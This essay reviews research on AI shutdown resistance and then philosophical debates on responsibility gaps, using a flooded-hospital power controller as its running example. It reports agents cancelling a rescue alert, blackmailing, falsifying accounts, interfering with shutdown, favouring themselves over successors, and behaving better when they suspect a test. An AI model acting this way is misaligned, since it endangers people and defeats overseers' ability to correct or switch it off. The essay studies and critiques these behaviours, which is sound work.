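The duty engineer's order to switch off protects patients only if the controller obeys it. Unlike a relay, an AI agent that plans its own steps might work against such an order, even without any wish to survive.

### Why a goal can be a reason to keep running

Suppose the controller's only goal is to keep the wards supplied for as long as possible. It can't switch circuits when it is off, so almost every plan that serves this goal requires it to stay on. The same is true of most other goals, such as delivering parcels or proving theorems. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that capable agents with different final goals tend to share some intermediate ones, including staying on.

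Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021. According to *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), they showed that where shutdown is final, most possible goals favour avoiding it, because it rules out every other outcome. Suppose a machine can end up in any of six conditions, one of which is being permanently off. If its goal is a random ranking of the six, "off" comes top only one time in six. The other five times, the machine does better by staying on.

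Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that a machine can have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is uncertain whether its plan is good. Suppose the hospital's controller expects a plan to save three patients with a probability of 60% and to kill four with a probability of 40%. Acting at once would save a net 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 lives on average. Letting an engineer who can recognise a bad plan decide would save 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, because she would stop the plan if it were bad. But if the controller is certain that the plan will save three patients, it expects no benefit from her review. If she wrongly stops one good plan in ten, deferring to her would save an expected 2.7 lives instead of 3, which gives the controller a reason to disable the switch even if its certainty is mistaken.

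Neither result shows that real systems will resist shutdown. Designers don't give a hospital controller a random goal, and they could choose one that rewards obedience to the engineer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that both the informal and the mathematical cases for expecting resistance need substantial further assumptions and evidence. It adds that methods for making agents accept shutdown also make them perform worse, so developers need to know how large the problem is before using those methods.

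### The cancelled rescue alert

In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of 16 language models from several developers. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the tests. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company. In the most extreme test, an executive who planned to replace the agent was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. An automatic call for emergency help passed through the agent, which could cancel alerts.

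On average, the models cancelled the call about 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Salib, a law professor, takes the results very seriously but calls the server-room scenario "contrived". The researchers had deliberately left the agents few options besides accepting replacement and doing harm. In some versions of a related test, in which agents could blackmail the executive, emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind. The rates therefore describe what these models did when less harmful options seemed unavailable, and a hospital can't use them to estimate how often its own agent would end up in such a position.

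The threat of replacement mattered in the blackmail test, since no model attempted blackmail in the control runs without it. But it wasn't necessary for every kind of misconduct. In another test, the agents faced no threat, only a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's new direction, and all 16 models leaked confidential documents, at rates from 4% to 100%.

### Four agents and a hospital's power supply

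Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, studied a case much closer to the flooded hospital. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, and each lost one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give one another power, or tap an outside grid. The researchers told the models in the prompt that this grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that tapping it was forbidden and directly harmed people. They ran the simulation 570 times with 11 models.

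Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Gemini model almost never tapped the grid. When power was scarce, agents running Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it an average of 31.3 times per run, in which the four agents had 52 turns in total. Equal shares of the battery would have kept all four going. Agents almost never gave each other power, whichever model they used.

Scarcity made this behaviour worse in some models, but it explains only part of it. In the version with plentiful power, the agents began with enough to last all 13 turns, yet the Qwen agents still tapped the grid 19.7 times. The researchers had made survival the agents' goal, so the experiment tested whether agents with that goal would respect a prohibition, not whether they would adopt the goal by themselves. The result suggests that a hospital controller instructed to "stay on" might not obey a second instruction to protect the wards.

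Under scarcity, moral instructions in the prompt reduced the Qwen agents' taps of the grid from 31.3 to 20.8. A message describing guilt, sent after an agent tapped the grid, reduced them to 6.9, and to 3.9 when the agent also kept a record of the episode. The models were small or old even for 2025, and the harm to patients existed only as a warning in the prompt.

### SurvivalBench: public and private answers

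*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 cases in fields such as healthcare and finance. In each, the model chose between a lawful option that might lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that would keep it running. The researchers asked 20 models for two answers to each case, a "superficial thought" for users and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see.

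GPT-5 Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its private ones. Grok 4 chose it in 2.7% of its public answers and 68.2% of its private ones. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it less than 3% of the time in both, but it refused to choose in about a third of the cases.

The private answers are weak evidence of what a model would do. Asking a model for two separate thoughts, one of them secret, encourages it to invent a contrast. One Qwen model made harmful choices more often in public (25.3%) than in private (1.3%), which is hard to explain if the private answer reveals a hidden motive. Lu and colleagues caution that there is no agreed way to find out a model's real thoughts. When they asked three small models for a single answer, the harmful option's share was only 4% to 8%.

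Those lower rates rose when the researchers added a short text about the model's importance. Qwen3-8B's rate went from 8.2% to 14.6% with a reminder of its benefits to society, and to 46.4% with a text that stressed its mission and called a switched-off system useless. A supplier might get a similar effect by telling the hospital's controller that patients cannot do without it.

Lu and colleagues also had four models use software tools to manage a company's accounts over five simulated years. They told the models they would be dismissed after consecutive losses. All four reported honestly in the two profitable years. By the third year of losses, they falsified the report in 40% to 80% of runs. These percentages are rough because each model did only five runs, but the models took actions in this test instead of picking an option from a list.

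### ConflictBench: lives, resources and deception

*ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, March 2026) tests agents in 150 multi-turn scenarios covering three kinds of conflict. In one scenario, an industrial control agent can prevent an explosion that threatens workers only by diverting power in a way that destroys the agent. In another, an agent allocates power between factories that serve its assigned task and homes where people's lives are in danger. In a third, a research agent faces an ethics review, and being fully honest will get it restricted and eventually replaced.

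The table shows how often the agents consistently put human interests first when eight models worked from text alone.

| Conflict | Scenarios | Average of the eight models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's existence or human safety | 51 | 82% | 75% | 90% |
| The agent's task or people's share of a scarce resource | 47 | 62% | 40% | 74% |
| Honesty or the agent's continuation | 52 | 30% | 10% | 52% |

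The agents did best when someone was about to die and the connection was obvious, but their average of 82% means they still failed almost one time in five. They did much worse when deception would keep them running and nobody was in immediate danger. Scores in the resource scenarios fell in between, but these scenarios mostly test loyalty to an assigned task, so a low score need not involve self-protection. A hospital might care more about failures of this kind, because a controller that follows the wrong priorities when allocating power can harm patients even when its own operation isn't threatened.

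GPT-4o-mini put human safety first in 75% of the life-or-death scenarios but reached a good outcome in only 59%, because it often failed to complete the necessary steps in time.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents that had chosen to save people rather than themselves would stick to that choice. The researchers kept increasing the pressure and gave the agents chances to abort. GPT-5 aborted in 40% of cases, and in 49% when it also saw video of the damage to itself. With text alone, Qwen-Plus aborted in only 2%. An agent could have many chances to reconsider during a ten-hour flood, so choosing correctly at the start would not be enough.

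GPT-5 helped write the scenarios, judged the agents' priorities and was one of the models tested. Its judgements matched human ones in 89 of 100 sampled cases, which is decent but leaves room for bias. The agents could choose only from fixed lists of actions, so they could not find a compromise that the designers hadn't thought of.

### Would an agent recommend its own replacement?

A controller that estimates how much patients need it might overestimate that need. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) measured a similar bias in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave a model the test scores of an installed AI system and a slightly better candidate, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once as the installed system and once as the candidate. If it recommended against switching in the first role and in favour in the second, its role had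 determined the advice, because the scores were the same both times.

Across 1,000 scenarios, this happened in 3.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. More than half of the 23 models exceeded 40%. The bias was worst when the candidate was better by less than two percentage points. In those cases, installed systems often cited switching costs that they dismissed when they were the candidate. Letting a model reason for longer usually reduced the bias, which fell from 85.6% to 41.6% for Qwen3-8B.

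The models only gave advice here, and no human safety was at stake. Part of the effect may also come from the models' tendency to argue for whatever role the prompt assigns. But whatever the reason for the exaggeration, a hospital should get the estimate from someone other than its controller.

### SurvAIval: fifteen models with tools

The most detailed study, SurvAIval, appeared in November 2026. In each of its 142 scenarios, an agent uses software tools to work for someone. A simulated person raises a problem, and the agent learns from its own checks that solving it involves the agent being shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The person then leaves the decision to the agent. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent must file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks, and the report will end the agent's use.

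Zhang and colleagues counted any attempt by an agent to prevent, delay or reverse such an outcome as self-protection, whatever the reason. An AI judge rated the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules checked the record of its actions for the necessary step. A second AI judge agreed with the first in 96% of episodes on whether self-protection had occurred.

Agents protected themselves in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of those, or nearly one in five of all episodes, the person did not get the outcome they needed. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 61% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer as Claude Haiku 5.5, had one of the lowest rates, so knowing who developed a model does little to predict its behavior.

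Models with similar totals can also behave very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the outcome in almost nine out of ten of its cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly delayed, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. The researchers count that as self-protection because the person had already delegated the decision, although they accept that deferring can be reasonable. The flooded hospital, for example, might want its agent to check with the duty engineer once more before shutting itself down.

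Requests to give up access or computing power produced the most self-protection, at 69%, and all 15 models showed some. Requests to accept shutdown, the usual subject of such research, ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision. This could be a problem for the hospital, whose best option may be a reduced mode that draws 3 kW instead of 10, because an agent might resist an order to enter that mode more than an order to shut down.

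Most of SurvAIval's scenarios concern matters such as handing work to a successor, accepting monitoring or reporting a fault, not a choice between the agent and a human life. The 26.4% figure therefore does not measure how often agents would let someone die to keep running. ConflictBench's life-or-death scenarios come closer to measuring that, but it tested older models.

In 12 of the scenarios, the researchers changed one condition at a time. When they set every condition to encourage self-protection, agents blocked the necessary outcome in 24% of episodes.

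| Change to the scenario | Change in blocked outcomes, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The agent faces restriction instead of permanent deletion | −12 |
| Others can do the work without the agent | −8 |
| The step happens by default unless the agent stops it | −8 |
| The person asks for each of the first checks in turn | −7 |
| The person puts the safety of those at risk first | −7 |
| The scenario exaggerates the consequences into a disaster | −6 |
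| A better successor is available | −5, not significant |
| An outside reviewer will receive the full log | −4, not significant |

If the hospital trained its staff to run the panel, it would have a rehearsed manual routine, which is one example of others doing the work. Training would then make the controller easier to do without and make an AI agent less likely to resist being switched off. The prospect of an outside review had no clear effect, so a hospital shouldn't count on logging alone to deter an agent.

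These effects come from 12 scenarios with nearly the same plot, and most models ran each scenario only twice. The simulated person also fell silent after handing over the decision, while a real engineer would probably repeat the order.

### The clinic's notes

When agents in SurvAIval protected themselves, they most often cited what would happen to them as the reason (37%), followed by the task (30%) and concern for other people (19%). Because a stated reason may not be the real one, the researchers compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who stood to lose from the agent's decision.

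| Decision | Self-protection in one version | Self-protection in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare data for a monitoring tool | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or an employee |
| Take a knowledge test | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% if the memory holds a free clinic's only notes | 10% if it holds no such notes |
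| Choose which services survive a cost cut | 64% if an ordinary tool would go | 51% if the agent would go |

The monitoring and test results suggest that agents sometimes act for their own continuation, since they behaved worse when they were the ones who stood to lose. The clinic's notes suggest a different motive, because the coding agent loses the same thing in both versions and its own stake therefore cannot explain a rise from 10% to 54%. Many agents were most likely protecting the clinic and its patients. In the cost-cut scenarios, there is no sign that agents favoured themselves, as the same behaviour occurred at least as often on behalf of an ordinary tool (64% against 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant).

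Concern for the clinic does not make all of this behaviour acceptable. An agent could have served the clinic just by telling the person that the notes existed nowhere else, and the researchers counted against agents only keeping or copying the memory. As with Asimov's First Law, concern for patients can become a reason to disobey a shutdown order. The hospital needs an agent that reports what the patients would lose and then obeys.

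### Unclear instructions, role-play and awareness of being tested

Agents may resist shutdown because their instructions conflict. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models that faced shutdown partway through a task. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), several models interfered with the shutdown to finish the task, at rates of up to 97%, despite explicit instructions not to. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that the models may have been trying to reconcile an order to complete the work with an order to allow the shutdown.

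Later evidence suggests that clear instructions help, but only partly. According to Zhang and colleagues, stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced interference in most of the models Palisade tested but did not eliminate it. In SurvAIval, more specific instructions roughly halved the number of cases in which agents cited the task, but did not change the number in which they cited their own fate. A hospital should still write clear priorities, because doing so takes little effort.

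Role-play is another possible explanation. Language models learn from human writing, including many stories about machines that resist being shut down, and a model may continue such a story when a prompt resembles one. Zhang and colleagues suspect something like this in Qwen3.8-27B, whose recorded reasoning kept returning to its assigned goal. But making the scenarios more melodramatic slightly reduced blocked outcomes, which would be unexpected if the agents were mainly role-playing.

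If role-play explains this behavior, that tells us something about the agents' motives but does little to make them safer. An agent playing a character with a survival instinct can cut off a hospital ward as effectively as an agent that has the instinct. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) likewise holds that such experiments do not show that current systems want to survive, but it still recommends restrictions and monitoring.

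Agents may also recognise a test. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it called the situation a test. If that pattern holds generally, tests underestimate the danger. In SurvAIval, by contrast, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B called almost every episode a probable test in their recorded reasoning, yet protected themselves in 29% and 48% of those episodes. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-protection only from 68% to 60%. Awareness of testing therefore seems to affect some models a great deal and others little.

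Evaluation awareness is also becoming more common. Anthropic's report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares this with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because without that estimate a low rate of misconduct could mean that the model is safe or that it behaved well because it suspected a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company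 less certain. The change was not specifically about self-protection.

### What developers tell models about shutdown

Developers have started writing down how their models should respond to being switched off. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibit models from pursuing self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to undermine people's ability to shut it down or retrain it, but lets it disagree openly. It also asks Claude to behave the same "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed".

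Microsoft published a draft code for its own models on 14 September 2026. It bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under the code, a model facing the conflict in Palisade's trials would have to accept shutdown. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so none of the experiments can show whether it works.

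There is some evidence about how much written rules determine a model's behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 come from the same developer and presumably fall under the same constitution, yet Opus had one of the lowest rates in SurvAIval and Haiku had a rate of 61%. Part of that gap may be less worrying than it looks, since Haiku often handed decisions back to people, which a developer might want. But the rules clearly leave much of each model's behavior to be settled in training.

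A shutdown rule also covers only part of the hospital's problem. A controller could obey every order to switch off and still use 10 kW that the wards need, because nobody had told it to use less.

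## Who is responsible when the system put itself first?

Suppose the hospital's controller kept its full 10 kW throughout the flood, and the wards lost power after six hours. Two patients whose breathing machines ran from ward sockets died in the seventh hour. A boat arrived with battery-powered machines after seven and a quarter hours. If staff had switched the controller off at the start and worked the circuits by hand, the sockets would have stayed live for eight hours, and both patients would probably have survived.

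If a manager had used that power to heat an office, the families would know whom to blame. Because the power went to the controller, it is less clear that anyone deserves blame, and some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame.

### How Matthias and Sparrow argued for a gap

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre, named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns the house down, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual works in a similar way. It tells the operator what the machine will do, and so hands over control of it. His argument about learning machines has four premises:

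1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control each action.
3. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it has information they lack or works too fast for them.
4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

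The first three premises imply that some harms will have nobody who can fairly answer for them, and the fourth makes such harms hard to avoid. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the business loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the delay doesn't prove that anyone built it badly. In a footnote that matters a great deal for the hospital, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such a lift without a proper warning.

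Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. His first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people when no one can be responsible treats them "like vermin".

Sparrow then rules out each candidate. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, since they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they could not predict everything a system that learns would do. Armies already hold commanding officers responsible when artillery shells miss, but Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair as weapons increasingly select their own targets. He rules out the machine because punishment requires something that can suffer. Whether an AI could ever deserve blame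 is a separate question. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but understands too little to deserve blame.

Matthias wanted morality and law to adapt to the responsibility gap, while Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Sparrow's moral premise seems at least as strong in a hospital, where patients have put themselves in other people's care. His conclusion is harder to apply there, because refusing to install a controller may also lead to deaths.

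### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this debate has mostly concerned only one kind of responsibility. They distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot explain their own part in what happened. A doctor might be unable to tell the families why the ward lost power when it did.
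- **Public accountability:** a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor's programmers made the important choices and will not disclose them.
- **Active responsibility:** people who build or use the system do not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. The supplier may think that patient safety is the hospital's business, while the hospital assumes that the supplier has dealt with it.

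None of these requires a machine that learns. Large organisations have long had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which dozens of people each contribute a little to a disaster and none does enough to be an obvious culprit. AI makes this worse by adding more contributors and a component whose behaviour is hard to explain.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the supplier compensates the families, they may still not learn why the patients died. Engineers could reconstruct the controller's behaviour a month later without proving that anyone could have predicted it on the night. The active responsibility gap seems the most important for the hospital, because it opens first and people can still close it before anyone dies.

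### Which premise do the sceptics reject?

Johannes Himmelreich rejects the claim that nobody has enough control to be responsible. He argued in 2019 that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm even when they do not choose its targets, and that being in command can itself make a person responsible. On this view, a hospital manager who could have refused or removed the controller is not excused by the fact that the controller set the switches.

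In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues against the idea that the conditions for responsibility are fixed. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that people can adapt to new technology. He is right that people adapt, but the staff and families could also get used to blaming whichever engineer was on duty, and that would not make the blame fair.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may exist but says that their defenders have not explained when they arise. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is clearly to blame, even though the vehicle acted autonomously. A gap can therefore arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. This is compatible with Matthias's first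 two premises but greatly reduces the number of cases in which they matter.

Königs also argues that the remaining gaps would do little harm, because people would still be blamed for carelessness and so would still have a reason to be careful. He disputes Sparrow's moral premise, arguing that there are other ways to respect the dead, such as a monument or a minute's silence, and that the best way is to kill fewer people. Marc Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a gap in responsibility must matter, given what the two words mean. He seems right about the words, but a hospital would still have to decide how many lives it should give up to avoid a gap.

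The argument about incentives assumes that carelessness can be detected, but in a project with many contributors and poor records it often can't. It also assumes that everyone knows what reasonable care is. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI failures to the collapse of a bridge, which society accepts if the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that engineers alone shouldn't decide. They note that courts have become less willing to let doctors' professional opinion settle what counts as medical negligence.

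John Danaher goes further than Königs and welcomes some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that some decisions are tragic because the person making them wrongs somebody whatever they choose, and that leaving these decisions to a machine can spare people that burden. Choosing between intensive care and the wards is one such decision. But Susienka objected to delegation on the grounds that somebody ought to bear that burden, and the doctor's discomfort may send her to the ward to look for another option.

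### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control began as a demand in debates about weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into a philosophical theory with two conditions. The conditions apply to the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations, so an arrangement built around a very simple machine can meet them if the people involved do their part.

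The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. One test is to change a reason and see whether the behaviour changes. If a patient who needs a breathing machine moves onto a ward, the ward's power should become harder to cut. If electricians arrive who can do all the switching, the controller should give up its 10 kW. A controller that takes the same 10 kW in every case is not tracking the patients' needs, even if it happens to be right on most nights.

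The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design, build and use the system to understand what it can and cannot do. The same person must also recognise their moral role and be able to act on it. The condition would not be met if, for example, the supplier's engineers knew the controller's priorities but gave little thought to patients, and the nurses caring for those patients had never heard of the priorities.

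Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the theory to a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian. The human operator in the car could have braked, so she had control in the narrow sense. But Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed this in order to attract technology companies. The car's behaviour also reflected those decisions, and the two philosophers think some blame probably belongs to the people who made them.

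Spreading responsibility this widely makes it harder to identify who is in control. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has pointed out that some reasons belong to nobody in particular. If the controller makes a choice because it would save more lives, it is tracking a reason that everyone shares, and that cannot identify the person in control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) answer in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people's roles identify them. Everyone has a reason to want the ward patients to live, but the hospital's managers have that reason as part of their job.

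### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. Such a person protects the system's reputation and the people who built it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although an indicator light had misled them about a valve that was stuck open.

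The overloaded Zurich air traffic controller in the Überlingen collision suffered an extreme form of this. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004. A Swiss court later convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, of negligent homicide.

The Uber operator is a more doubtful example. She failed in her one duty by looking at her phone instead of the road. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, although the company had given her the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, a task in which people's attention predictably drifts. She was partly to blame, but she may also have carried blame that belonged to others.

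### Can people take on responsibility voluntarily?

If nobody would otherwise be responsible, perhaps someone could agree to be. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person in a prestigious post should accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does, in exchange for the prestige. The hospital's chief executive might sign such an agreement before the controller goes live.

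Maximilian Kiener rejects their proposal in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) because under it people accept liability to blame and punishment. He proposes that they instead take on answerability, a duty to explain and justify what happened to those it harmed. A person could take on this duty by saying so, before or after the harm, much as a person gives consent. Kiener's version seems better. A chief executive who promises to take the blame for anything has done nothing wrong by promising, so blaming her would be a kind of scapegoating, even though she agreed to it. But she can promise to find out what happened, tell the families, and answer their questions.

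In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that many people are already answerable, whether they volunteer or not. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and drove on. On Kiener's account, people are answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything the duty required. Engineers, testers, regulators and users could all be answerable for the same crash, and adding more of them doesn't reduce what each one owes. He therefore thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, and that the difficulty is handling so much of it.

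Kiener and Matthias do not really contradict each other, since Kiener writes about a duty to answer and Matthias mostly about blame and liability. *Responsibility gaps and technology*, a survey of the debate, similarly traces the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. The distinction matters in practice to the families, who might get an honest explanation from six people and still find that none of them did anything wrong, or get six partial explanations that do not fit together.

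### Four versions of the flooded hospital

The same two deaths could have happened in four ways. Except where noted in the table, the hospital has trained its staff to switch circuits by hand, so based on the earlier figures, the controller should have been off.

| Version | What caused the deaths, besides the flood | Who failed in a duty | Who deserves blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer ranked the controller first | A setting that reserved 10 kW for the controller | The designer, and the hospital if it knew of the setting | The designer, if they could foresee that patients would need the power |
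| The hospital never trained its staff | The controller's consumption and the lack of training | Hospital managers | Managers who could have arranged training and did not |
| The priority emerged in training | The controller's learned behaviour and the decision to install it | The supplier and the hospital, unless they tested and limited it | Those who installed it without checking, if anyone |
| A supervisor had eight seconds to veto | The controller's consumption and the absence of a veto | Whoever chose the eight seconds | The same people, and the supervisor only in unusual cases |

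**The designer's ranking.** The controller did what the designer had written, without any learning, so Matthias's argument does not apply. The designer may still have an excuse. Suppose the supplier sells the same controller to office blocks, where reserving 10 kW harms nobody, and the manual describes the setting clearly. If the hospital installed it without changing the setting, most of the blame moves to the hospital, just as control passes to the user with the manual in Matthias's account of ordinary machines. If the manual left the setting out, the hospital had little chance of finding it.

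Keeping the controller on was probably right, because untrained staff would have put more lives at risk in intensive care than were at risk on the wards. The people in the building that night may have done nothing wrong. Had the staff been trained, switching the controller off would have been better, and the two patients would have had power until the boat came. The managers therefore contributed to the deaths by not training the staff months earlier. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew and could afford. A manager who asked for the money and was refused deserves much less blame than the board that refused. It would be unfair to blame a nurse who opened the wrong circuit on a panel she had never seen before.

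The controller announces that it will stay on at full power for the rest of the night unless the supervisor objects within eight seconds. A forty-word warning takes ten seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, and the supervisor would then have to compare the risk in intensive care with the risk on the wards. Although there was a person in the loop, the tracing condition fails because that person did not have time to make an informed decision.

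The hurry was unnecessary, since the controller could have raised the question in the first hour. The designers also chose what would happen if nobody answered. If silence had meant "switch off", the overwhelmed supervisor's failure to answer would have done no harm. The people who chose the time limit and the default are to blame if they could have foreseen a busy night, and anyone planning for hospital emergencies obviously could. The supervisor would deserve some blame only for a separate failure, such as ignoring an hour of earlier warnings.

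### Does an unspecified priority leave a real gap?

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the system learned in training to put itself first. Developers might, for example, have trained the controller on thousands of simulated floods and rewarded it for keeping intensive care supplied. The simulation had no staff who could take over, so every run in which the controller lost power went badly. The controller learned to supply its own circuits before the wards, though no programmer wrote that rule and it appears nowhere in the code.

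Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, describes a similar case in which a worker presses the start button in an automated car factory, a part is missing, and the robots improvise a substitute that isn't in any blueprint. He thinks it may be too much to hold the worker entirely responsible for the result, but he also denies that the robots decided anything, since they only ran a program that allowed them to adapt.

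Matthias's second premise is true of the hospital's controller, since nobody could have predicted that it would keep exactly 10 kW at that hour of that flood. But blame does not usually require such precise foresight. A person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is to blame if a child fires it, even though they couldn't have predicted which child would pick it up. By late 2026, tests had already found AI agents protecting themselves without being told to, so both the supplier and the hospital could have foreseen this kind of failure.

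Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it kills civilians. They argue that the commander can deserve blame for choosing to use an unpredictable weapon, even without having chosen the victims. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) similarly argue that such harms in general are either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators and others. They think the real problem is machines whose level of risk is unacceptable.

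Matthias's fourth premise, that simpler machines cannot do the work, also fails here, because a fixed rule based on the battery level could have managed the flood. A hospital needs a better reason than convenience to choose a learned controller with unknown priorities over a rule it can check, so the decision to deploy the controller is usually itself the fault.

There are two replies to this. First, blame for taking a risk is different from blame for the deaths. Managers at another hospital might have bought the same controller just as carelessly, and so done the same wrong, but never had a flood or a death. Second, a human engineer who deliberately let two patients die to keep her own equipment running would deserve far more blame than a manager who skipped some tests. If a controller does the same thing and only a negligent manager can be blamed, some of that blame is missing. Königs discusses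 only gaps in which responsibility disappears completely, so his argument does not cover one in which it shrinks.

The other reply is that people may have been careful. Suppose the supplier ran 500 realistic simulated floods, with staff in them this time, and the controller gave up its power correctly in every one. Those results would justify 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 0.6% of floods, but not that it never fails. If a failure kills 0.5 people on average, as before, the remaining risk is at most about 0.003 deaths per flood. A controller that saved one more life per hundred floods than the fixed rule would be worth that risk. If it then failed in the real flood, its learned behaviour would be the cause and nobody would have been careless. That is a gap in blame even by Königs's definition, but it is much narrower than the one Matthias described, because it exists only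 if the supplier and the hospital have taken precautions.

### Setting the terms beforehand

Baum and colleagues describe what some of those precautions could be. They argue that an agent that takes many small steps is hard to supervise, because approving each step defeats the purpose of having the agent, while looking only at overall results catches problems too late. In their example, an AI secretary declines meetings for a professor who heads a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them go to students, whom the professor has a duty to supervise.

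They propose "anticipatory oversight", in which the person in charge writes down the terms before the agent starts, inspects the record afterwards, and revises the terms. The terms cover the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. For the hospital, the terms might be that the controller exists to keep patients alive until relief arrives, may never draw more than 3 kW while a ward is at risk of losing power, and must call the duty engineer as soon as it forecasts a shortage.

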